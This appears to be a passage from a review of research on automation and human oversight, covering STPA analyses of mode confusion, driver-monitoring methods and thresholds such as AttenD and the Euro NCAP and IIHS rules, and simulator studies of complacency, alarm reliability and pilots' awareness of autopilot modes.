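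In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted STPA to systems in which people and automation share control, and applied it to the Boeing 777 autopilot. In their general diagram, the operator and the automation each have a model of the process they control. The operator updates their model from the process itself and the automation's reports. The automation's model depends on its sensors, the operator's inputs and its own earlier actions. Either model can be wrong, so the analysis has to trace where the information in each comes from.

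In an MIT master's thesis, *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, Basnight (2025) applied this approach to tiltrotors, which take off like helicopters and then tilt their rotors forward to fly like aeroplanes. A tiltrotor's thrust lever controls altitude when the rotors point up and airspeed when they point forward. Basnight listed 18 unsafe actions by the pilot and 11 by the flight computer for a design similar to the V-22 Osprey.

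In one of Basnight's scenarios, the pilot slows to land while the computer tilts the rotors automatically. At a hover, the automatic tilting switches off. The pilot then abandons the landing, thinks the rotors are tilting forward again and uses the thrust lever to control speed, but the lever changes the altitude instead. The display correctly shows that the automatic tilting is off, so checking the display alone would find no fault. Basnight suggests a clearer indication, but also suggests removing the surprise by either leaving the automatic tilting on until the pilot turns it off or letting it switch off only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels.

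In another scenario, the computer has the mistaken model. The aircraft hovers into a headwind, and its sensors measure speed relative to the air, so the computer treats the wind as forward motion. It starts to tilt the rotors while the pilot is trying to stay in place. One remedy is to measure the wind separately. Another is a cue when the rotors begin to move, which would at least let the pilot respond. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Basnight's analysis does not estimate how likely they are.

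Other recent work applies STPA to trains and medical robots. A 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki, summarised in a list of STPA research from MIT, examined the semi-automatic driving planned for Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen. In one scenario, spoken and signalled instructions conflict and delay the driver's response, although no component has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes how analysts look for missing, delayed or unclear feedback, and for operators' mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves. They can turn these findings into testable requirements, such as a time limit for a message or a step where the operator confirms an action.

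MIT's list also includes a blind comparison from 2022. One team of experts analysed a system with STPA, and another analysed it with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method. The system had flaws that had already caused trouble, but neither team knew about them. The STPA team identified hazardous human and automated behaviour that the HAZOP team missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the trouble. This is better evidence than a demonstration on an invented design, but it covers only one system, and one of the paper's four authors, John Thomas, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

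Thomas had earlier worked with Megan France on a 2016 study of four automated-parking designs for General Motors. They found 50% more unsafe actions to prevent in the highly automated designs than in the others. More automation made some driver errors matter less, but it introduced new errors by both the driver and the automation. Counting unsafe actions helps designers see how many they must guard against, but it doesn't measure risk, because one common unsafe action can do more harm than ten rare ones.

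### The operator in the model

Both methods need a description of what the operator believes. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) calls extracting an accurate mental model from an operator a continuing challenge. One proposal it covers is to build a model from questionnaires, then refine and check it until the analysts have the smallest one that is still safe. Rushby argued that designers do not need any particular person's model. If a plausible belief, such as one taught in training, leads to a surprise, the design deserves attention even if not every pilot holds it. This approach works well for finding faults, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence, because real operators may hold beliefs that the analysts never tried.

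Rushby also suggested that if even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. By that measure, the amber icon makes the system slightly more complex, because the driver now has four states to learn instead of three.

Comparing state machines cannot show whether the driver will see the icon. An amber icon, a chime and a vibrating seat are interchangeable in the model because each marks the state called Waiting, but they are very different to a driver looking at the navigation map. Rushby acknowledged that the method did not address problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention or by difficulty recalling the right mental model. An STPA analyst can list "driver does not notice the icon" as a cause, but cannot tell from the design whether that will happen once in ten times or once in a thousand.

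Tests with real drivers can answer that, but their evidence about drivers' understanding is open to interpretation. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, note that researchers often infer how well drivers understand the automation from their behaviour. A driver who keeps both hands on the wheel when the icon turns amber may have understood the change, or may always drive that way.

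## How disengagement and mode confusion are measured

Researchers and carmakers can't observe attention or belief directly, so they infer them from things they can record, such as hands on the wheel, gaze direction or answers to questions. Each measure captures only part of disengagement, and two measures of the same driver can give conflicting results.

### Hands on the wheel

Many cars use steering torque, the twisting force that hands apply to the wheel, to infer whether a driver is holding it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 2020 Tesla Model 3s that worked this way, with software from 2021 and 2022. The cars had a cabin camera, but Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, did not yet use it to monitor drivers. The sensors registered a hand only if it moved the wheel. They could therefore miss the hands of a driver holding the wheel lightly on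 a straight road, and a driver reading a message could trigger them by nudging the wheel.

Capacitive sensors detect touch rather than force, so they also register a hand that isn't moving. They can't detect what the driver is looking at or what the other hand is doing.

Drivers can also cheat the systems that monitor them, and *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), includes a test for this. A tester straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the wheel, then holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. To pass, the car must give an alert within 15 seconds. IIHS runs a similar test without the weight, even on hands-free systems, because a driver holding a phone in both hands is not ready to steer.

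### Where the eyes point

A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. Software uses the face to estimate head direction and the eyes to estimate gaze direction. In *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*, Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné distinguish "owl" movements, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Drivers usually make lizard movements to look at something close to their view of the road and owl movements to look at something further from it. A system that tracks only the head can detect a look at the passenger but may miss a look at the instrument panel. IIHS tests detection of head and eye movements separately. In one test the driver lowers only their eyes to the centre of the steering wheel, and in the other they lower their head as well.

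Camera-based eye tracking can also fail when the driver's eyes are hidden. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires monitoring to work across a wide range of ages, skin tones and lighting, but allows the system to stop working when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, as long as the car notifies the driver within ten seconds.

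Even a perfect estimate of gaze direction does not show how far away the driver is looking. After the fatal Philadelphia crash, NTSB investigators sat a driver in a similar Ford Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not see an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

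In Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*, Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP raised the same problem with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, saying that drivers might watch a film on a phone mounted on the wheel. Euro NCAP now awards points to cars that detect phones in several positions near the driver's line of sight. However, its test of phones held against the windscreen excludes the area straight ahead of the driver.

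Current monitoring also misses drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else. Simulator studies have documented this cognitive distraction well, according to Palao and colleagues, but evidence linking it to real crashes is scarce. People can also look straight at something without noticing it, as the crew in Norman's account did with a turned control wheel. Conversely, a driver who checks a mirror before changing lanes is paying attention while looking away from the road ahead.

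### Adding up glances

The simplest way to judge a gaze record is by its longest glance away from the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels 92 metres during a 3-second glance. US guidelines for in-car devices recommend that no single such glance last more than 2 seconds, according to the NTSB.

Someone using a touchscreen usually looks back and forth between the screen and the road, and a half-second glance at the road may be too short to notice a stopped car. An accumulated-glance rule therefore adds up the time spent looking away over a longer period and sets a limit, such as 10 seconds in any 30.

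A glance buffer also takes account of how long the driver looks at the road between glances. The best-known example is AttenD, which the Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed. It works like a small tank of attention:

- The buffer starts full, at 2 seconds.
- It drains by one second for every second the driver looks away from the road.
- When the driver looks back, it stays level for 0.1 seconds while the eyes adapt, then refills at the same rate.
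- Looks at the mirrors or speedometer do not start to drain it for the first second.
- If it reaches zero, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted.

Palao and colleagues illustrate the buffer with three one-second looks away from the road, separated by half-second looks back. The first look away leaves 1 second in the buffer, and the first look back raises it to 1.4. The second look away lowers it to 0.4, and the second look back raises it to 0.8, so the buffer runs out 0.8 seconds into the third look away.

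The table shows an invented ten-second record of a driver entering an address on a touchscreen.

| Time (s) | Driver looks at | Length (s) | Total time away (s) | Buffer at end (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.4 | Touchscreen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.4–2.0 | Road | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2.0–3.8 | Touchscreen | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0 (empty at 3.1) |
| 3.8–4.3 | Road | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 4.3–5.9 | Touchscreen | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0 (empty at 4.7) |
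| 5.9–6.6 | Road | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 6.6–8.1 | Touchscreen | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0 (empty at 7.2) |
| 8.1–8.5 | Road | 0.4 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 8.5–10.0 | Touchscreen | 1.5 | 7.8 | 0 (empty at 8.8) |

The longest look away is 1.8 seconds, so a rule that allows 3 seconds would never produce an alert, however long this pattern continued. AttenD classes the driver as distracted after 3.1 seconds. The count under the rule of 10 seconds in 30 is 7.8 seconds by the end of the record, and the rule would produce an alert about three seconds later if the pattern continued.

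The 3-second rule can also produce an alert when the accumulated rule does not. If a driver watches the road for 5 seconds, studies the map for 3.2 and then looks up again, the glance at the map is long enough to trigger the 3-second rule, but it adds only 3.2 seconds towards the accumulated rule's 10.

The result also depends on how long the driver must look at the road to reset the timer. Every look at the road listed in the table would reset it under the 0.2-second threshold in Ford's BlueCruise 1.0, but none would under a 2-second threshold. The NTSB found that the driver in the San Antonio crash was making similarly brief looks at the road just before the impact.

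AttenD also simplifies attention by refilling its buffer at the same rate on an empty motorway as at a busy junction, where a driver needs longer to take in what is happening.

### Thresholds in current tests and rules

Two rating programmes and two sets of regulations set time limits for responding to an inattentive driver.

| Test or rule | Version or date | Status | When the car must respond |
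|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Version 1.2, July 2026 | Voluntary rating | After one look away of 3 to 4 s, or 10 s of shorter looks within 30 s |
| IIHS | Version I, March 2024 | Voluntary rating of Level 2 systems | For the top marks: two kinds of signal within 10 s, a third kind or a slowdown within 20 s, and a slowdown by 35 s at the latest |
| EU distraction warning | New models from 2024, all new vehicles from July 2026 | Law | After one look away of 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, or 6 s at 20 to 50 km/h |
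| UN Regulation 171 | 2024 text, with changes proposed in April 2026 | Approval rule for Level 2 systems | Request within 5 s, stronger request within 8 s, instruction to take control within 13 s, emergency stop begun within 18 s |

These times are not directly comparable. The NTSB notes that the EU requirement covers manual driving as well as partial automation. IIHS starts timing when the driver looks down and takes both hands off the wheel, and an early visual-only alert does not meet its 10-second limit. All its gaze tests use one continuous look down, so a car could pass them without adding up short glances. The NTSB was still citing the 2024 version of the IIHS protocol in March 2026.

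Accounts of Euro NCAP's rules often include an outdated 2-second reset. In the 2023 rules, as Palao and colleagues describe them, the 30-second period restarted once the driver had looked at the road for at least 2 seconds. The NTSB lists this reset as a current requirement, but it is not in the version the NTSB cites, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), or in the 2026 version. Both require only that the driver look back long enough to fully interpret the road situation. They mention 2 seconds elsewhere, as the minimum time the car must keep its collision warning or braking more sensitive after a distraction ends.

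Manufacturers now declare their own reset times. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver keeps each look at the road shorter than the declared time, and the alert may come up to 2 seconds early or late. Euro NCAP also accepts other ways of detecting repeated glances. Two cars could therefore earn the same points but respond differently to the driver in the table.

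Drivers may also hear fewer alerts than the thresholds alone would trigger. Euro NCAP lets a car stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one, provided the car makes its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive when the driver is distracted.

The evidence supports the general pattern behind the thresholds much better than it supports the exact numbers. Palao and colleagues say that crash risk is best understood for single long glances. For repeated short glances, they say only that risk increases "at some point". The 100-Car Study, which filmed American drivers during everyday driving and reported its results in 2006, found that looking away for a total of more than 2 seconds within about 6 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. In the invented record, the driver looks away for 4.8 of the first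 6 seconds.

But drivers in that study were driving manually. A car that steers itself is less likely to drift during a long glance, but its driver may be slower to notice a hazard, so the same threshold may not suit both manual and partially automated driving. The IIHS protocol lists the institute's research on partial automation but does not derive the 10-, 20- and 35-second limits from crash data.

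Designers must also consider how often a threshold would produce an alert. According to Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), drivers in ordinary use met Euro NCAP's definition of a long distraction once every 1.1 hours and its definition of repeated short glances once every 4.8 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would therefore get about one long-distraction alert a day, and there would rarely be a crash or near-crash to show that it mattered. Seeing Machines sells driver monitoring systems, and one of its employees, Lenné, co-wrote the paper explaining Euro NCAP's thresholds, so an independent check of these figures would be useful.

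### Other tasks and test signals

Gaze records show where drivers look but not what they are doing, so researchers label each frame of video with activities such as eating or holding a phone. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, trained annotators labelled glances, hands and secondary activities this way in the video surrounding 3,858 attention reminders. A second annotator reviewed a random 30% of the video segments, and a senior annotator reviewed another 10%.

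Such checks matter because simple agreement between annotators can be misleading. If drivers look at the road in 90% of frames, two annotators who guessed at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of them. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators who agree on 91% of these frames therefore score only 0.5 out of 1.

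Video coding captures visible activities well, but a daydreaming driver and an attentive one may look identical on video. The results also depend on which footage is coded. Mueller and colleagues coded each sequence of reminders and the 10 seconds before and after it. This footage suits a study of how drivers respond to reminders, but it is not a random sample of their driving.

A probe signal can reveal some of what video misses. In the detection response task, the driver presses a button as soon as they notice a light or small vibration, which comes every 3 to 5 seconds. Slow or missed responses suggest that the driver's mind is busy, but they don't show what it is busy with, because a difficult merge can slow the response as much as a phone call. The frequent probes also make a drive less monotonous, so the method is poorly suited to studying boredom.

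### Takeover time and quality

Takeover time is usually the time between a takeover request or automation failure and the driver's first deliberate action, such as braking or steering. It is easy to measure, but a driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong. Researchers therefore also measure the quality of the takeover, for example by how hard the driver brakes, how far the car strays from its lane and how close it comes to a collision.

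How long a takeover lasts and how drivers brake during it depend heavily on the situation. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), people in a driving simulator took over from automation for either an unexpected pedestrian or a crash scene ahead. They did this with no other task, while holding a conversation, or while doing an "n-back" task, which requires keeping recent items in memory. With no other task, the takeover manoeuvre lasted about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less for the crash scene. Drivers also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian.

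The drivers were not necessarily less ready for the pedestrian, because avoiding someone who is moving may require a longer manoeuvre. Researchers comparing takeover durations from two experiments with different hazards could easily mistake a difference between the hazards for a difference between the drivers.

The conversation and the memory task had no statistically significant effect on the length of the manoeuvre, but the estimates were imprecise. For the pedestrian, the results are compatible with the memory task making the manoeuvre anywhere from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, so they do not show that the task was harmless.

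### Signals from the body

Heart rate, sweating and brain activity can change while a driver's behaviour stays the same, so they are attractive measures of hidden disengagement, but they are hard to interpret. Azimi and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and counted its short spikes. They found fewer spikes in total when drivers had a conversation or memory task than when they had no task, although extra mental work might be expected to produce more. The number of spikes per minute did not change significantly. Because a total count also depends on how long the recording lasts, the lower counts may not reflect a change in arousal.

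The same study measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain with light sensors on the forehead. To remove the effects of heartbeat and breathing, the researchers filtered out changes faster than 0.08 Hz (one cycle every 12.5 seconds). They then averaged the signal over each condition. These averages can show whether one condition demands more mental work than another, but not when a driver's attention lapses for two seconds.

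Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. In the pedestrian scenario, drivers rated mental demand 1.3 points lower with the memory task than with no task, and also reported less effort and frustration. The researchers had predicted that the extra tasks would raise the ratings. The lower ratings fit Warm's view that watching for rare events is itself hard work. Alternatively, the memory task may have kept people alert enough to find the takeover easier. In either case, a low workload rating does not show that a driver is thinking only about driving.

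### Finding out which mode operators think they are in

An operator can be fully attentive and still be wrong about which mode the automation is in, so measures of gaze and workload cannot identify mode confusion. Researchers have to compare what the operator believes the automation is doing with what it is actually doing at that moment.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, measures what operators know about their situation during a simulation. The researcher freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions such as "Is the car steering?" or "What will the aircraft do at 5,000 feet?" The simulation then resumes, and the researcher scores the answers against its records. Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what happens next, and the questions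 can cover all three.

The result can depend on when the freezes occur. Suppose the invented car from the previous section spends 5% of the time that lane centring is switched on in Waiting, when the car is not steering. A driver who always believes that the car is steering would answer correctly at 95% of randomly timed freezes, but would be wrong at every freeze during Waiting. To detect mode confusion, researchers have to put some freezes just after mode changes, but not so regularly that participants learn to expect them.

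Researchers must also allow for guessing. If a share k of drivers know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess, the expected share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 80% therefore suggests only 60% of drivers knew the answer.

SAGAT also tests memory. A pilot who cannot recall the mode once the screen is blank may have known where to find it, and checking a display when needed can be a good way to work. SAGAT also requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real car on a motorway.

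Researchers can instead ask about the current mode while the operator is working and the displays are visible. They can also time the answer, since a long delay suggests that the operator had to look it up. But the question prompts the operator to check the mode, so someone who had not looked at the icon for ten minutes may look at it, answer correctly and be less confused from then on. The wording also matters, because a driver asked to name the mode might correctly answer "Cruise" without realising that this means they must steer.

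Other questions test general knowledge of the system. IIHS showed owners of partly automated cars a video of a driver gently steering within the lane, to test whether they knew how their own system would respond. The correct answer depends on the brand, because General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped centring the car when the driver steered, unlike Ford's and Nissan's systems. Owners who don't know how their system responds are likely to misjudge the mode at some point, and even those who do know may not notice when lane centring stops.

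The third approach is to record errors of action, such as pressing a button that does something else in the current mode, or failing to steer after lane centring has stopped. These errors matter directly for safety, and researchers can count them without interrupting the operator. But they are rare, and this approach misses confusion that ends before the operator has to act.

Errors can also have other causes. A driver who fails to steer in Waiting may believe that the car is steering, or may know that it isn't but be distracted by a phone. Recording the driver's gaze and questioning them right after the error can help to distinguish these cases. A better mode display might help a driver who thinks the car is steering, but a distracted driver needs something to bring their attention back to the road.

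### Rated trust and observed behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In a widely used one, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including ones about whether the system is reliable or deceptive. Such questionnaires are quick, and researchers can use them before and after a drive to see whether an alert or a failure changed people's trust in the system.

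A high trust rating does not by itself show that a driver trusts the system too much, because that also depends on how well the system performs. An overall rating also doesn't show how a driver's trust differs between situations, so researchers would have to ask separately about, for example, following moving traffic and approaching a stopped car.

Behavioural measures include how often drivers check the road, how long they keep their hands off the wheel and whether they switch the system on. In a 2016 simulator study, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers who reported more trust tended to monitor the automation less often. But behaviour does not always reflect trust. A driver may look away to deal with a crying child despite distrusting the system, or watch the road out of habit despite trusting it completely.

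Attention reminders make behaviour an even less reliable measure of trust. If a car sounds an alarm whenever the driver looks away from the road for too long, drivers who trust the system and drivers who distrust it may look at the road equally often, because both want to avoid the alarm.

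## Laboratory and flight-simulator experiments

Experimenters can control how often automation fails and what information people get from it. This lets them test whether reliable automation makes people monitor it less, and whether a different alarm or display would help.

### Watching automation while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that relying on automation can make people miss its failures. Forty people used a simplified flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some participants, at either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions, and switched between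 these two rates every ten minutes for the others.

People detected 82% of the malfunctions their automation missed when its reliability kept changing, compared with 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant condition included automation that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so predictability may have affected detection more than the automation's accuracy did.

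When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Boredom alone would not explain that. More likely, the tracking and fuel tasks drew attention away from gauges that the automation already seemed to be monitoring. Moray and Inagaki's objection still applies, however, because the experiment counted missed failures and did not record how often people looked at the gauges.

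Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2001) studied 18 air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes. The controllers were worse at detecting potential conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they actively managed it. They were also worse when traffic was heavy. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended leaving controllers in charge of keeping aircraft apart.

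In later experiments, published in 2005, controllers used an aid that detected conflicts automatically. It improved their performance and reduced their workload when it worked. But when the aid was inaccurate, controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the consequences are, which a simulation built around a failure can't show.

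### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during computer tasks with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly three-quarters of the alarms when 75% were true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

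Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if true and false alarms look the same and both kinds of error are equally serious. When 75% of alarms are true, an operator who always responds is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Matching would also make low alarm thresholds look much worse. In the earlier example, where only 1.9% of alarms were true, operators who matched that rate would act on about 1.8% of hazards. The higher threshold caught half of the hazards, and half of its alarms were true, so matching operators would act on 25% of hazards. This is a large extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues tested no rate of true alarms below 25%. Operators who can check an alarm with a quick glance also have a better option than responding at random.

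### False alarms against misses

In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in two experiments published in 2006. Participants flew a simulated drone through a series of mission legs, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. With a miss-prone aid, participants may have neglected those tasks to check the gauges because they could not trust the aid to warn them of failures.

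*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared people who had no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was right 60% of the time and whose errors were mostly false alarms or mostly missed failures. The results were also consistent with separate effects on compliance and reliance.

Two other experiments found that compliance and reliance are only partly separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an aid. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, but false alarms affected both and did more harm to performance overall. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied how often alarms were true and how often silence was safe. Compliance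 depended only on how often alarms were true. Reliance, measured by response times and by how much evidence people required before acting, depended on both.

The prediction about compliance therefore held in these experiments, but the prediction about reliance needs correcting, because people who hear many false alarms also trust the system less when it is silent. If designers lower an alarm's threshold to make silence a safer sign that nothing is wrong, operators may not take advantage of the added safety.

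False alarms may not always be worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for conflicts on a traffic display. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied less but did better on the tracking task, while miss-prone alerts hurt performance. One factor Wickens and Colcombe discuss is how obvious an error is. An alert about an aircraft that is coming close but will pass safely may seem reasonable even though it is technically false, whereas an alert about a gauge that plainly reads normal may seem broken.

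In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% of the time. That figure is an average and depends on the task. In an experiment with alarms that tended to miss events, even people whose system was only 68.75% reliable detected more events than a group without alarms. But they had to work harder at dividing their attention and did relatively worse on another task.

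### Alarms that say how likely the hazard is

Ordinary alarms give the same warning whether a hazard is nearly certain or doubtful. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested a "likelihood alarm", which used either colours or synthetic speech to indicate how probable a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while also judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition. The graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily increase attentional demands.

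Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones in a two-task experiment published in 2014. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more and performed better on both tasks. Some participants could also check the raw data behind an alarm. This improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but it worsened their performance on the other task only with ordinary alarms, presumably because people with graded alarms could save their checking for the doubtful cases.

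Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found that three levels of alert were no better than two for their student pilots. An extra level can help only if it separates cases that need different responses. It changes little for a pilot who would look at the traffic display after any alert, but it could help a plant controller choose between a quick check and a shutdown. Operators also have to learn and remember the extra level.

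### What pilots know about their autopilot's modes

In a study published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had substantial airline experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers created situations during the flight and asked questions during quiet periods to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

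Most pilots managed routine tasks such as changing the route. They had much more trouble with less common ones:

| Task or question | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with automatic throttles on | 4 |
| Name both main throttle-mode indications expected during take-off | 5 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
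| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft is locked on to the runway signals | 3 |

The first result is the most serious. Below 64 knots, the throttles move forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot also disconnects the automation. Sixteen pilots left out that step when they described what they would do. When asked about it directly, three realised their mistake, and two others said they would hold the throttles back "just in case". These descriptions are weaker evidence than observed actions would be, because a pilot who felt the throttles move might well hold them back.

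During the simulated descent, the experimenters cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main display indicated this by removing symbols, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. An empty space is easy to overlook, like the blank window in Rushby's autopilot case.

Pilots also entered new targets but forgot to activate the mode that would follow them. Five of the six trainees made this error, nine times in all, and two of the 14 experienced pilots made it once each. In ten of the 11 cases, the button for the forgotten mode was on a different panel from the keyboard used to enter the target. Experience evidently helped, and a message that no mode was following the new target might also help.

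A display's layout can cause pilots to miss information even when they look for it. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

### Looking at the mode without acting on it

The 1994 study could not show exactly where pilots were looking. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens addressed this with an eye-tracking study published in 2007. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. During the flight, the experimenters artificially changed the displayed modes to see whether the pilots noticed. Afterwards, they tested the pilots' understanding of the automation.

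The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode indications. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* gives the clearest example. During cruise, the experimenters put the aircraft in a mode that would prevent it from beginning its planned descent. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the indication of the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

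A flashing light might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at the indication. It would have done little for the nine who looked but either misread the mode or did not know what it meant for the descent. A message such as "Aircraft will not descend" could have helped both groups. Mumaw and Billman write that appropriate control actions are perhaps the "gold standard" for evaluating pilots' attention and awareness.

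A second pilot offers less protection than one might expect. In another simulator experiment, the pilot flying looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is climbing or banking, for an average of 48 seconds with the autopilot on and 213 seconds without it. The monitoring pilot's time also fell with the autopilot on, from 59 seconds to 40, and both pilots looked more at the navigation display. Their gaps in attention therefore tended to overlap. Mumaw, Billman and Feary found the same tendency across eye-tracking studies in their NASA review, *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, and argue that the two pilots should divide their attention in a more complementary way.

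Researchers have tried to make mode changes more noticeable. One experiment with 19 pilots and aerospace engineers moved the mode indications from the main flight display to the panel below the windscreen. Smaller pupils suggested a lower workload with the new position, but neither pupil size nor glance length shows that a pilot will notice an unexpected change. Aaron Sklar and Sarter tested detection more directly in 1999, signalling unexpected mode changes to flight instructors with a visual cue, a vibration on the wrist, or both. The instructors detected more changes and responded faster when they got a vibration, and other visual tasks did not weaken its effect. However, a vibration can convey only limited information, and pilots would still have to find out which mode they were in.

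### Letting people see the automation fail

Training is another way to correct people's expectations. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people in a process-control simulation with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants had seen the aid fail during training. The experimenters measured how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. This measure of complacency does not depend on whether the person made an error, so it avoids much of the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to.

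Participants generally checked less than they needed to. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but many still did not check everything. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it had generally checked little, although some who had checked little did not follow it.

These failures occurred in training, where participants could learn from them safely, so the result does not conflict with Bainbridge's warning against faking failures during real work. The result does not show how long the benefit lasts. It could fade, because a trainee who sees the aid fail twice in an afternoon and then work for a year has good reason to trust it more.

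Mumaw, Billman and Feary doubt that telling pilots to stay vigilant will work, because nobody can sustain attention throughout a duty period. They recommend teaching pilots to plan their monitoring around the demanding parts of a flight and to tell each other what they expect the automation to do next. Research by Casner and Schooler, which Mumaw and Billman cite, gives some support to the idea. Pilots' minds wandered during monitoring, but the pilots seemed able to limit this when they expected a short, important period.

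### Displays that explain the automation's reasoning

Norman wanted automation to report more of what it was doing. Researchers now study this as "transparency", which usually means showing the operator the reasons for a recommendation, the expected outcome or the system's uncertainty. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested it in 2016 with people who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. Software proposed plans, some of them unsuitable, and participants chose which to use. They made better choices when the display added the software's reasoning, and better still when it also showed projected outcomes and uncertainty. Neither their decision time nor their workload increased.

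Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 2022 and found a promising pattern of better situation awareness and performance without extra mental workload. But many of these experiments required participants to respond to a recommendation, which prompted them to read the explanation. A pilot or driver supervising automation that keeps running without asking for a response has no such prompt.

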